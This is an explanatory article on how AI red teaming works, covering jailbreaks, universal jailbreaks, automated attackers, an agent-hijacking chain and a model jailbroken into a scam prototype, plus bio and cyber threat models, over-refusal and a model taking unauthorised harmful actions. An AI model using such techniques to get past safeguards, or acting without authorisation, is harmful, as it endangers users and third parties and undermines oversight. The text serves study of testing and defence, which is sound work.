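# Red teaming of AI systems: how it is done and what it shows about real-world harm

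## What red teaming is and what question it answers

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. AI red teamers usually get access to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types, and try to make it produce something its developer wants it to withhold. This might be abuse aimed at some group, a private address or, in the most intensive exercises, help with a biological weapon. The official US definition, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, is "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the entry, this often happens in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. Outsiders also red team products on their own initiative.

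Safeguards are the measures developers use to keep users from getting harmful answers. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They may also use classifiers, which are separate models that check the user's request or the main model's answer and block what they classify as harmful. People and software may also monitor accounts and ban abusers. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that makes the model give help its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak works reliably across many harmful requests of the same kind. It is more worrying because someone working on a long project, such as building a weapon, needs answers to many questions. When developers release a model, they commonly publish a system card, a report that describes their tests and safeguards. Outsiders tend to find red-teaming results there.

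### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a military exercise, Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified computer systems. AI developers later borrowed the term from computer security, where its meaning is fairly settled. NIST's glossary defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation in order to improve the organisation's defences.

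The analogy is imperfect because it is much less clear when an attack on a language model has succeeded. People who break into a computer network generally know they have succeeded because they have gained access they were not supposed to have. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 that did not settle what it means to "break" a model.

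Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for language models. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, automated the whole exercise. One model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier, used for scoring rather than as a safeguard, flagged the offensive answers. An attacking model with no special training wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them, more than 18,000, drew offensive replies. The team then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a question drew an offensive reply, and the rate rose above 40%. The chatbot was the same throughout, but the attacking model had settled on one productive trick, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. A failure rate therefore depends on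 the attacker as much as on the system being tested.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) hired 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with four levels of protection. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated their own success from 0 to 4. The workers decided for themselves what "harmful" meant. Judged by an automatic harmlessness score, models trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds showed no such trend. Systems that generated sixteen replies and showed only the least harmful were the hardest to attack at every size. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that these systems tended to resist attacks by being evasive, which means that a system can do very well in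 red teaming by being unhelpful.

Both lines of work continue. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, automates red teaming at scale through self-play, in which models improve by playing against one another or themselves. Majumdar and colleagues object that red teaming began as a way to question a plan's assumptions, ideally before anyone carried it out, but in AI has shrunk to hunting for flaws in a finished model. They want red teams to ask at the outset whether a product needs AI at all. This is a reasonable criticism of how organisations make decisions, but it does less to undermine testing finished models, which can still answer a narrower question, provided that readers know which question that is.

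### Benchmarks, capability tests and studies of users

People now use "red teaming" for nearly any test of an AI system, which is a practical problem for anyone writing rules. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* points out that red teaming is one phase of testing, and that a legal duty to "red team" can be interpreted in many ways unless people agree on what that phase includes.

Red teaming is most often confused with benchmarking, which puts a fixed set of questions to every model in the same way. Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024, counts the difference among its main lessons. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for it in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. First, a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of, and new capabilities may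 bring new ones. Second, harm depends on where a product is used, so the same model is much more hazardous when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories.

One of their operations illustrates the first reason. To test whether a recent model could talk people into risky behaviour, the team jailbroke it with a false assurance that nobody would get hurt, gave it persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software so it could hold a spoken conversation. This produced a working prototype of an automated scam. A list of standard questions would not have revealed this danger, because it came from combining the model with other tools. However, evaluators can use a benchmark to compare many models on the same data with little effort, which one-off operations don't allow. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary, and what red teamers discover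 can become part of later benchmarks.

A capability test measures what a model can do at all, so evaluators would rather run it without safeguards. CSET notes that people often use the term interchangeably with "red teaming", but the two can give different results. Suppose a jailbreak gets a small model to answer a question about nerve agents, and the answer is useless. The safeguard failed, but the model had little dangerous knowledge. A larger model might refuse every time and still have the knowledge. A published result is therefore very hard to interpret unless it makes clear whether it reports on the safeguards or the capability. For tests of safeguards, CSET sensibly suggests including an unguarded version of the same model, so that readers can see what the safeguards prevent.

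*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out three levels of testing, each with its own questions. Model testing checks whether the system performs as claimed. Red teaming measures how many violations testers can produce and identifies the conditions under which the safeguards fail or hold. Field testing examines how often people come across information that helps or harms them in regular use, how they perceive it, and what they intend to do about it.

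NIST tested this with harmless stand-ins. In one scenario, a chatbot had to discuss a television series without revealing anything past a certain episode, as a proxy for keeping dangerous information from people who ask for it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of them, on a scale where 10 is the most risk, and each had its highest score in a different type of test. The travel planner's risk score was highest in red teaming (2.88, against 2.36 in field testing and 0.72 in model testing). The television chatbot's was highest in field testing (4.29, against 3.55 in red teaming), and the meal planner's was highest in the scripted model test (6.30, against 3.39).

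These numbers are weak evidence. The pilot was small, the meal planner's script had only eight prompts, and the red-teaming and field scores include the testers' own opinions, while the model-testing scores come from annotators alone. Still, they count against the assumption that an adversarial test always shows the worst case, and that a system that passes it must therefore be fine for everyone else. NIST has continued with the approach and published a planning manual for evaluations of this type in September 2026.

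Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that a harmful output is probably worse when a well-meaning user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it. In one operation, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", without mentioning gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the results by hand. Testers can learn this way that a failure happens and how often it happens for their chosen prompts, but they need other methods to find out how many real people type similar prompts.

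### What a test can prove

Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, for example by finding a working jailbreak, but it cannot prove that none does, because the next attacker may try something the testers did not. CSET emphasises this limit and recommends treating results as a snapshot of what may happen under particular conditions, not as an assurance of safety.

The Anthropic exercise shows how large the gaps can be even with plenty of data. The models had learned partly from Python code, yet the researchers found no attack on their ability to write code, for instance by asking for a malicious program. Anthropic's own staff, probing the models informally, also found a whole class of successful attacks that was missing from the published collection, in which they asked the model to play a malevolent character. Nearly 39,000 attempts had passed it by. Perez and colleagues are careful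 on the same point. If no question draws a harmful reply, they write, that is evidence of low risk on the kind of questions tested, and even this assumes that the classifier recognises harm when it occurs. (A test in which no attack succeeds is a null result, and how much evidence it provides is partly a matter of statistics.)

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does not think this is peculiar to AI. Its *AI Red Teaming* cites Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, but nobody has one for a large language model facing arbitrary input, so in practice testers have to search for failures.

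Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work indicating that, for any response a language model has a non-zero probability of producing, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. If that is right, the claim that a model has no jailbreak is usually false, although a classifier outside the model might still catch the output. They conclude, as computer security did long ago, that defenders should aim to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. On this view, the useful finding is how much skill, time and access it took to break the system. In 2025 they judged that most models still took few resources to break.

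### From a test result to expected harm

Suppose, then, that a red team has found out how hard it is to get a harmful response. What does that tell us about harm in the world? Schwartz and colleagues use NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. It helps to split the probability into parts. The following formula is this reference's own bookkeeping device and comes from no published source:

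$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{s} f_s \times p_s \times c_s \times v_s$$

The sum runs over kinds of situation *s*. For each kind, *f* is how often it arises in a given period, *p* is the chance of a harmful response when it does, *c* is the chance that the response causes harm that would not otherwise have happened, and *v* is how severe that harm is. Red teaming mainly provides evidence about *p* in situations with a skilled attacker.

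Here is an example with two kinds of situation. All the numbers are invented, including the units of severity. An attacker's whole campaign counts as one situation, however many prompts it takes.

| Situation (invented figures) | Times a year (*f*) | Chance of harmful response (*p*) | Chance it causes extra harm (*c*) | Severity (*v*) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker wants help with a weapon | 10 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 200 |
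| Person in distress asks for advice | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |

The total is 300. A red team working on weapons would estimate one cell of this table, the 0.2. Its attacks would not show how many such attackers there are (ten in the table) or how often a harmful response changes what the attacker achieves (one time in a thousand). If that last figure were really one in ten thousand, the first row would drop from 200 to 20, but the red team's estimate would still be 0.2.

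Suppose the developer adds a stricter classifier that cuts the attacker's chance from 0.2 to 0.02. The red team can truthfully report a tenfold improvement, but expected harm falls only from 300 to 120 because the second row hasn't changed. The second row could also increase, because refusing or blocking a harmless request, known as over-refusal, can do real damage to someone who needs an answer. In NIST's pilot, an application committed a violation if it withheld permitted information or released prohibited information. If the stricter classifier also blocks some of the people in distress, so that their chance of a harmful response (counting a wrongful block as one) goes from 0.001 to 0.003, the second row rises to 300. The total is then 320, slightly worse than the original 300, and a red team that tested only for weapons would have recorded only the improvement.

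## Choosing the worst-case harms to test

A worry like "AI might help terrorists" is too vague to test. The team running the exercise first has to define a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. The team also has to agree on what kind of answer would help the attacker, because otherwise it can't tell whether an attack has worked. Finally, it has to settle what decision the result will inform, or the developer can publish the result and carry on as before.

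*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises and found that broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped a broad brief would lead to varied attacks, but it didn't always. In Anthropic's crowdworker study, some workers who were short of time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that are harder to elicit may then go untested. The paper lists questions for teams to answer in advance, including why they chose this vulnerability over others, how much risk they will accept, and whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's.

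### A worked example: help with a biological weapon

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two levels of biological misuse: a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a novel one. The table gives a testable target for each. Its details are invented and describe only roles.

| | Novice | Well-resourced group |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One person with a science degree and no experience of dangerous pathogens | A funded team that includes experienced specialists |
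| Goal | Produce something already known | Develop something new and more dangerous |
| Resources | Public literature, one paid account, a few months | A laboratory, staff, many accounts, several years |
| Likely sticking point | Practical laboratory skill that people rarely write down | Having new ideas and judging which would work |
| Answer that counts as help | Correct, specific troubleshooting over many steps that this person couldn't get elsewhere | Work that otherwise only a few specialists could do |
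| Decision | Are the safeguards good enough for general release? | Should development continue before stronger safeguards exist? |

Any such project goes through planning, getting materials, laboratory work and finally use. A model that helps with a stage the attacker could manage anyway adds little, so testers look for the stage where the attacker would otherwise fail. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mostly fail at laboratory work, because they lack hands-on knowledge and can't work out what went wrong.

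This affects what the red team should count as success. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of its safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across several steps. If that is right, a test focused on novice attackers should look for a universal jailbreak rather than one alarming paragraph.

Members of the well-resourced group can already do the laboratory work, and the bottlenecks OpenAI has identified for experts include creative ideation and novel design. A single good idea might help them a lot, and a test designed to detect sustained help could miss it. The group can also assign people to attack the safeguards full-time. A reassuring result from a test designed around novices is therefore not good evidence that the risk from this group is low.

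OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios for the novice level, each with a different pathogen and a different attacker, and uses them to check its safeguards at each stage. It is preparing four more for the expert level, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to help develop them. It doesn't publish the scenarios because they could help an attacker, but it has shown the first three to selected outsiders. This is a sensible precaution, but most readers of the system card can't check the threat model for themselves.

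Some real cases look more like the right-hand column than the left. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that state-backed research groups were among those it caught. Whether the models gave these people much uplift, meaning help beyond what they already had, is a separate question.

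### Why biological, chemical and cyber misuse come first

Developers put most of their effort into these three because the harm could be extremely severe and irreversible, and very few people would be needed to cause it. For most products, a developer can tolerate a small proportion of malicious users, but not when one of them could kill thousands by succeeding once.

People who work on biological risk often mention Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. They fear that AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups. The example supports the claim that a small group may want to carry out such an attack and partly succeed, but we can't infer from it how much difference a language model would have made.

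Chemical weapons such as sarin get less attention than biological ones. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators of both biological and chemical risk. Its single "biological and chemical" rating therefore depends largely on questions about biology, and readers concerned about chemical misuse would need separate evidence.

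Cyber misuse can be severe because one flaw may exist in millions of machines. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial controls, and an intrusion into international financial systems costing billions of dollars. Defenders can patch software afterwards, so the harm may be less permanent than that of a pathogen, though a patch doesn't undo earlier damage. OpenAI's cyber threat model also covers a case in which no user is malicious but the model takes a harmful action that nobody authorised.

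Cyber harms are also far easier to test. OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra a browser's source code and a goal, then supervised without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. This is close to observing the dangerous event directly. Nothing comparable is possible in biology, because "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon", as Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times). Biological testers must use substitutes, and each one relies on an assumption about what the real task requires.

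### How developers' thresholds set the targets

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to do something, such as add safeguards. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's in its Responsible Scaling Policy. They resemble each other for biological and chemical weapons:

| | Known weapons, less expert attackers | Novel weapons, expert attackers |
|---|---|---|
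| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats | Critical: help for experts in developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the full engineering cycle with no human intervention |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | CB-2: standing in for world-leading specialists |

*CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of the basic technical background described in CB-1. CB-1 covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

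OpenAI defines Critical separately for cyber. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that, for a model with this rating, OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model, and call for a halt to further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

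These ratings describe capability, so the public may not be able to get Critical-level help from a model rated Critical. Safeguards matter more for such a model, and the red team can use the rating to decide which attacker to imitate.

Turning a definition into a pass mark takes much judgement. To test for the High level, OpenAI gives its models four sets of laboratory questions and compares their scores with those of human experts. Astra refuses to answer some questions it could have answered, so OpenAI reports each score twice, once unadjusted and once with every refusal counted as a success.

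| Test for the High level | Threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that people rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests after adjustment, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. Whether it passed the third test depends on how refusals are treated. OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6, which was tested later, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as Astra but refuses less. It scored 78.3% on this test before adjustment and 85.0% after, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Astra's score of 63.3% before adjustment therefore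 probably greatly understates what it knows, and its 90.0% after adjustment somewhat overstates it, but the threshold still falls within the plausible range.

OpenAI has no obvious human score to use for Critical. It set the marks after internal discussion and advice from outside experts, 14 of whom it surveyed about the three newest tests, and it says most of the marks were difficult to set. Astra scored below the mark on all four tests, narrowly on one (0.528 against 0.600) and by a wide margin on another (0.45 against 0.75, for a version trained not to refuse).

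Developers can also rewrite a definition. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's policy used to define CB-2 as assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3, a model must instead be able to functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a higher threshold, because a model could speed up an expert team considerably without being able to replace those specialists.

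The difference has mattered in practice. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older wording, at least as ConductAtlas summarises it, that would have been hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold.

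### Where the latest models stand

By mid-November 2026, both companies treated their leading models as able to help less expert people with known weapons, but neither had declared that a model had reached its threshold for novel weapons.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra (September) and GPT-Rosalind-6 (October) High for biological and chemical risks and Critical for cyber. Astra was the first model at the Critical cyber level, and others soon followed, including GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. But all ChatGPT Plus subscribers can use Terra, so within two months of the first Critical cyber rating, OpenAI was relying on safeguards to prevent ordinary customers from misusing a model with that rating.

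Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's newest models, which are a single model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply to use Mythos, which is more permissive in biology and cybersecurity.

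Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2 either. As part of the evidence, expert teams worked with the model on two projects, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

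thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic never says what result would have triggered the threshold. This is a fair complaint. If 15 days is acceptable, readers would like to know whether 30 would be. Without a figure fixed in advance, each model only has to look like a modest improvement on the last, and a series of modest improvements could cross the line without anyone noticing. In an outside review of the same decision for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points to Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026.

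### What this choice leaves out

Exercises designed around worst cases tend to leave out many of the harms that people worry about. Some of these harms don't have the attacker that a threat model needs. If a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to some groups than to others, or makes lonely people more dependent on it, no adversary is pursuing a goal and no single answer is the harmful one. Other harms are left out because people disagree about what counts as harm. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but people disagree about where political bias begins, so a red team can't score answers for bias without taking sides.

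Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, ask who gets to choose which harms to test. They compare red teaming to the early years of content moderation on social media, when companies relied on their own employees to decide what was harmful and often underestimated what women and minorities had to put up with. OpenAI once described its approach as "starting with an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk". If the hypothesis is wrong, later rounds may never correct it, because testers mostly learn about the areas they test. Gillespie and colleagues argue by analogy and present no new data, and they say that nobody outside the companies has a clear picture of which harms get too little attention.

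Developers do consult outsiders, such as the virologists, synthetic biologists and researchers working on AI and biology who attended OpenAI's workshop. These experts are well placed to improve a biological threat model but unlikely to argue that the company should have been studying something else.

Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be useful, but say that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". Much of this criticism doesn't apply to a narrow exercise with a clear threat model, as long as the developer describes it as narrow. But a company invites the criticism if it tests only for weapons risks and then announces that its product is safe.

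Defenders of the worst-case approach can reply that society cannot learn from rare catastrophes by waiting for them. Suppose a kind of attack has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of getting through twenty years without one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the yearly risk were ten times smaller, the chance would be about 98%. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the risk is the lower one, and the record becomes informative only after the catastrophe has happened. With common harms, a developer can look at what went wrong last month and fix it. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before any model came near its upper levels, so it had a definition of Critical ready when Astra arrived.

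I think this reply justifies spending heavily on worst cases, but a developer can't use it to decide which ones to prepare for, because it applies equally well to any catastrophe somebody can imagine. Choosing among them requires independent reasons to believe that the attack is feasible and that AI would help. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists don't yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. In the invented example at the end of the previous section, whether weapons outranked everyday harms depended on how often a harmful response changes what an attacker achieves, which nobody can currently observe.

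The reply also doesn't address everyday harms. People can learn from everyday failures only if somebody collects the evidence, and a red team checking whether a model will help with weapons doesn't collect it. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, argue that developers should combine red teaming with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. Consultation seems especially relevant to the choice of harms, since it could let people outside the field add to the list before testing begins.

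## Choosing testers, access and instructions

Once a developer has decided which attacker worries it most, it has to choose who will play that attacker, how much access to the system to give these testers, and what to ask them to do. Each choice affects what the testers find, so a published result is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

### Who plays the attacker

Company staff usually test a model first. They know how the company trained it and which early results looked worrying, and they can begin before the company is willing to show the model to anyone else. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, suggest using staff early to work out where outside testers should concentrate. But staff probably share the assumptions of the people who built the system, so they may miss a harm that nobody at the company has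 thought of.

Outside experts can judge whether an answer is good. When OpenAI was preparing its o1 models, for example, scientists assessed how well the models could develop protocols for biology experiments. Ahmad and colleagues expect fewer people to be able to make such judgements as models improve, because it takes more knowledge to tell how dangerous a better model's answers are. But a virologist isn't necessarily good at jailbreaking and may give up when the model refuses, so a test that relied only on virologists could make weak safeguards look strong.

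Government institutes tend to find more complicated failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems under voluntary agreements. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and found two flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Someone who tested only the language model would have missed this attack, because part of the weakness was in ordinary software.

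These institutes also have gaps in what they cover. The posts that the AI Security Institute's red team published between February 2025 and November 2026 are about safeguards, sabotage, cheating in tests and similar subjects, and none is about ordinary users getting bad advice.

Paid crowds produce many attacks cheaply, but the nearly 39,000 attacks in Anthropic's 2022 study missed a whole class of jailbreaks. Public red-teaming events bring in people with a wider range of experience. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three such events. They think the events help teach the public how models fail, but object that participants can only evaluate systems that companies have already built.

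Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that public bounties bring in many varied submissions, while specialised teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge. Because bounty hunters are paid for valid findings, they have little financial reason to report something strange that falls outside the rules.

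Automated attackers are persistent. Government testers built a system that kept improving a weak universal jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards until it was effective. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. But an automated attacker optimizes for the score its designers gave it, so it is a poor choice for finding harms that the score doesn't measure.

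Adding more testers won't help much if they all think about the problem in the same way. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. They concluded that these practitioners tend to overlook where people use the model, who the user is and what kind of interaction they are having. This includes overlooking harms that develop over several turns of conversation.

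A sensible team for testing the novice biological attacker scenario in the previous section would include skilled jailbreakers and laboratory scientists. The jailbreakers could get answers the model is meant to refuse, and the scientists could judge whether those answers would help a novice. AISI's team for testing OpenAI's biological safeguards had both kinds of expertise.

### How OpenAI selects and briefs outside testers

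Ahmad and colleagues begin with the open questions about a model and choose people who might answer them. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. OpenAI also considers testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. Ideally, each area of testing comes with a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's staff generally set the first priorities, and the outside experts can then narrow or widen them.

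The written instructions may describe the model, its safeguards, the risks to focus on and how to record a finding. OpenAI often leaves testers free to explore when it wants to discover new risks, but it may specify the subject and the threat model when it wants to test a particular safeguard.

How testers reach the model influences what they try. A programming interface lets them send many prompts automatically. The consumer product is closest to what real users will have. A specialised feedback platform can show several answers to one prompt side by side, which makes comparison easier but steers testers towards narrower tasks.

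For each finding, testers typically record the prompt and the reply, the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why. OpenAI then has to decide whether the reply broke one of its policies and, if no policy applies, whether to write one. The answer is not always obvious. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model would sometimes unintentionally imitate the user's voice, which could help a fraudster but was also a defect in the product. OpenAI added safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voice.

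Developers can also turn a good finding into a test to rerun on later models. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took some of the red teamers' prompts, had GPT-4 write more like them, and used a classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each request. This is much cheaper than hiring the experts again but, like any benchmark, it covers only the kinds of problem somebody has already found.

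### What each level of access can show

Testers can have anything from an ordinary account to the model's weights. More access isn't always better, because each level supports a different claim.

| Access | What a result can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an outsider could get from that version at that time | What the model could do without its safeguards |
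| An early model, before release | Which dangers need attention before release | How safe the finished product is |
| A version with refusals or filters removed | How much help the model could give if those safeguards failed | How hard it is to get that help from the product |
| Knowledge of the defences | Whether the safeguards hold up against a well-informed attacker | How easily an attacker without that knowledge would succeed |
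| The weights themselves | What the model could do for someone able to alter it | Whether account bans and external filters work |

A successful attack is generally less alarming, and a failed one more reassuring, when the testers had more access. For AISI's work on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which began in May 2025, OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, its internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans for the testers. AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, but OpenAI points out that real attackers would have had none of these advantages, which also tend to shorten the time an attack takes.

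By the end of testing, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and developing one set off many warnings in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have been noticed and eventually banned, but the testers didn't observe this because bans were turned off. The inference seems plausible for someone with a single account, though a well-resourced group could spread its attempts over many accounts.

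The public product is the only version with every safeguard in place, including the bans. But it makes a poor test of capability because the safeguards get in the way. Limits on the number of requests may also prevent testers from collecting enough data, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. And testers get their results only after people have started using the product.

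Testing an early model gives the developer time to act on the findings, but it can give a wrong picture of the finished product's risks. The product may seem more dangerous than it will be if the early model lacks safeguards that the developer adds later, or safer if the early model is less capable and harder to use. Ahmad and colleagues warn that some findings will be obsolete by release.

Testing a model with its refusals removed shows how much harmful output the safeguards have to block. Anthropic gave government testers a series of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to each better-protected one. Testers can then see which layer of protection stopped an attack, whereas someone testing only the finished product might just see a refusal. Anthropic also showed them its classifiers' scores,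 so they could tell whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to working.

All the versions so far can be tested through what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, which means sending requests and reading the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of what happens inside the system, such as the classifiers' scores or the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Testers could use these probabilities to estimate how likely a rare failure is. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times will probably never see it. Grey-box access may also let testers train the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that its safety training had suppressed.

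White-box access lets testers see all of a model's internal workings and alter its internal state directly. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such changes revealed dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. These tests are most relevant to models whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker can retrain them on their own computer, where the developer can't stop them by banning an account. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the tests show what could happen if someone stole it.

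Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving this much access, since a tester could leak trade secrets or the details of a safeguard, or misuse an unprotected model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks, for instance by letting testers run white-box experiments through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. For now, most outsiders get much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they are often limited to black-box access and that developers decide whether they get any access at all.

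Access also includes how much time testers get. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer test, however, the developer may change the model considerably.

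### How much the instructions matter

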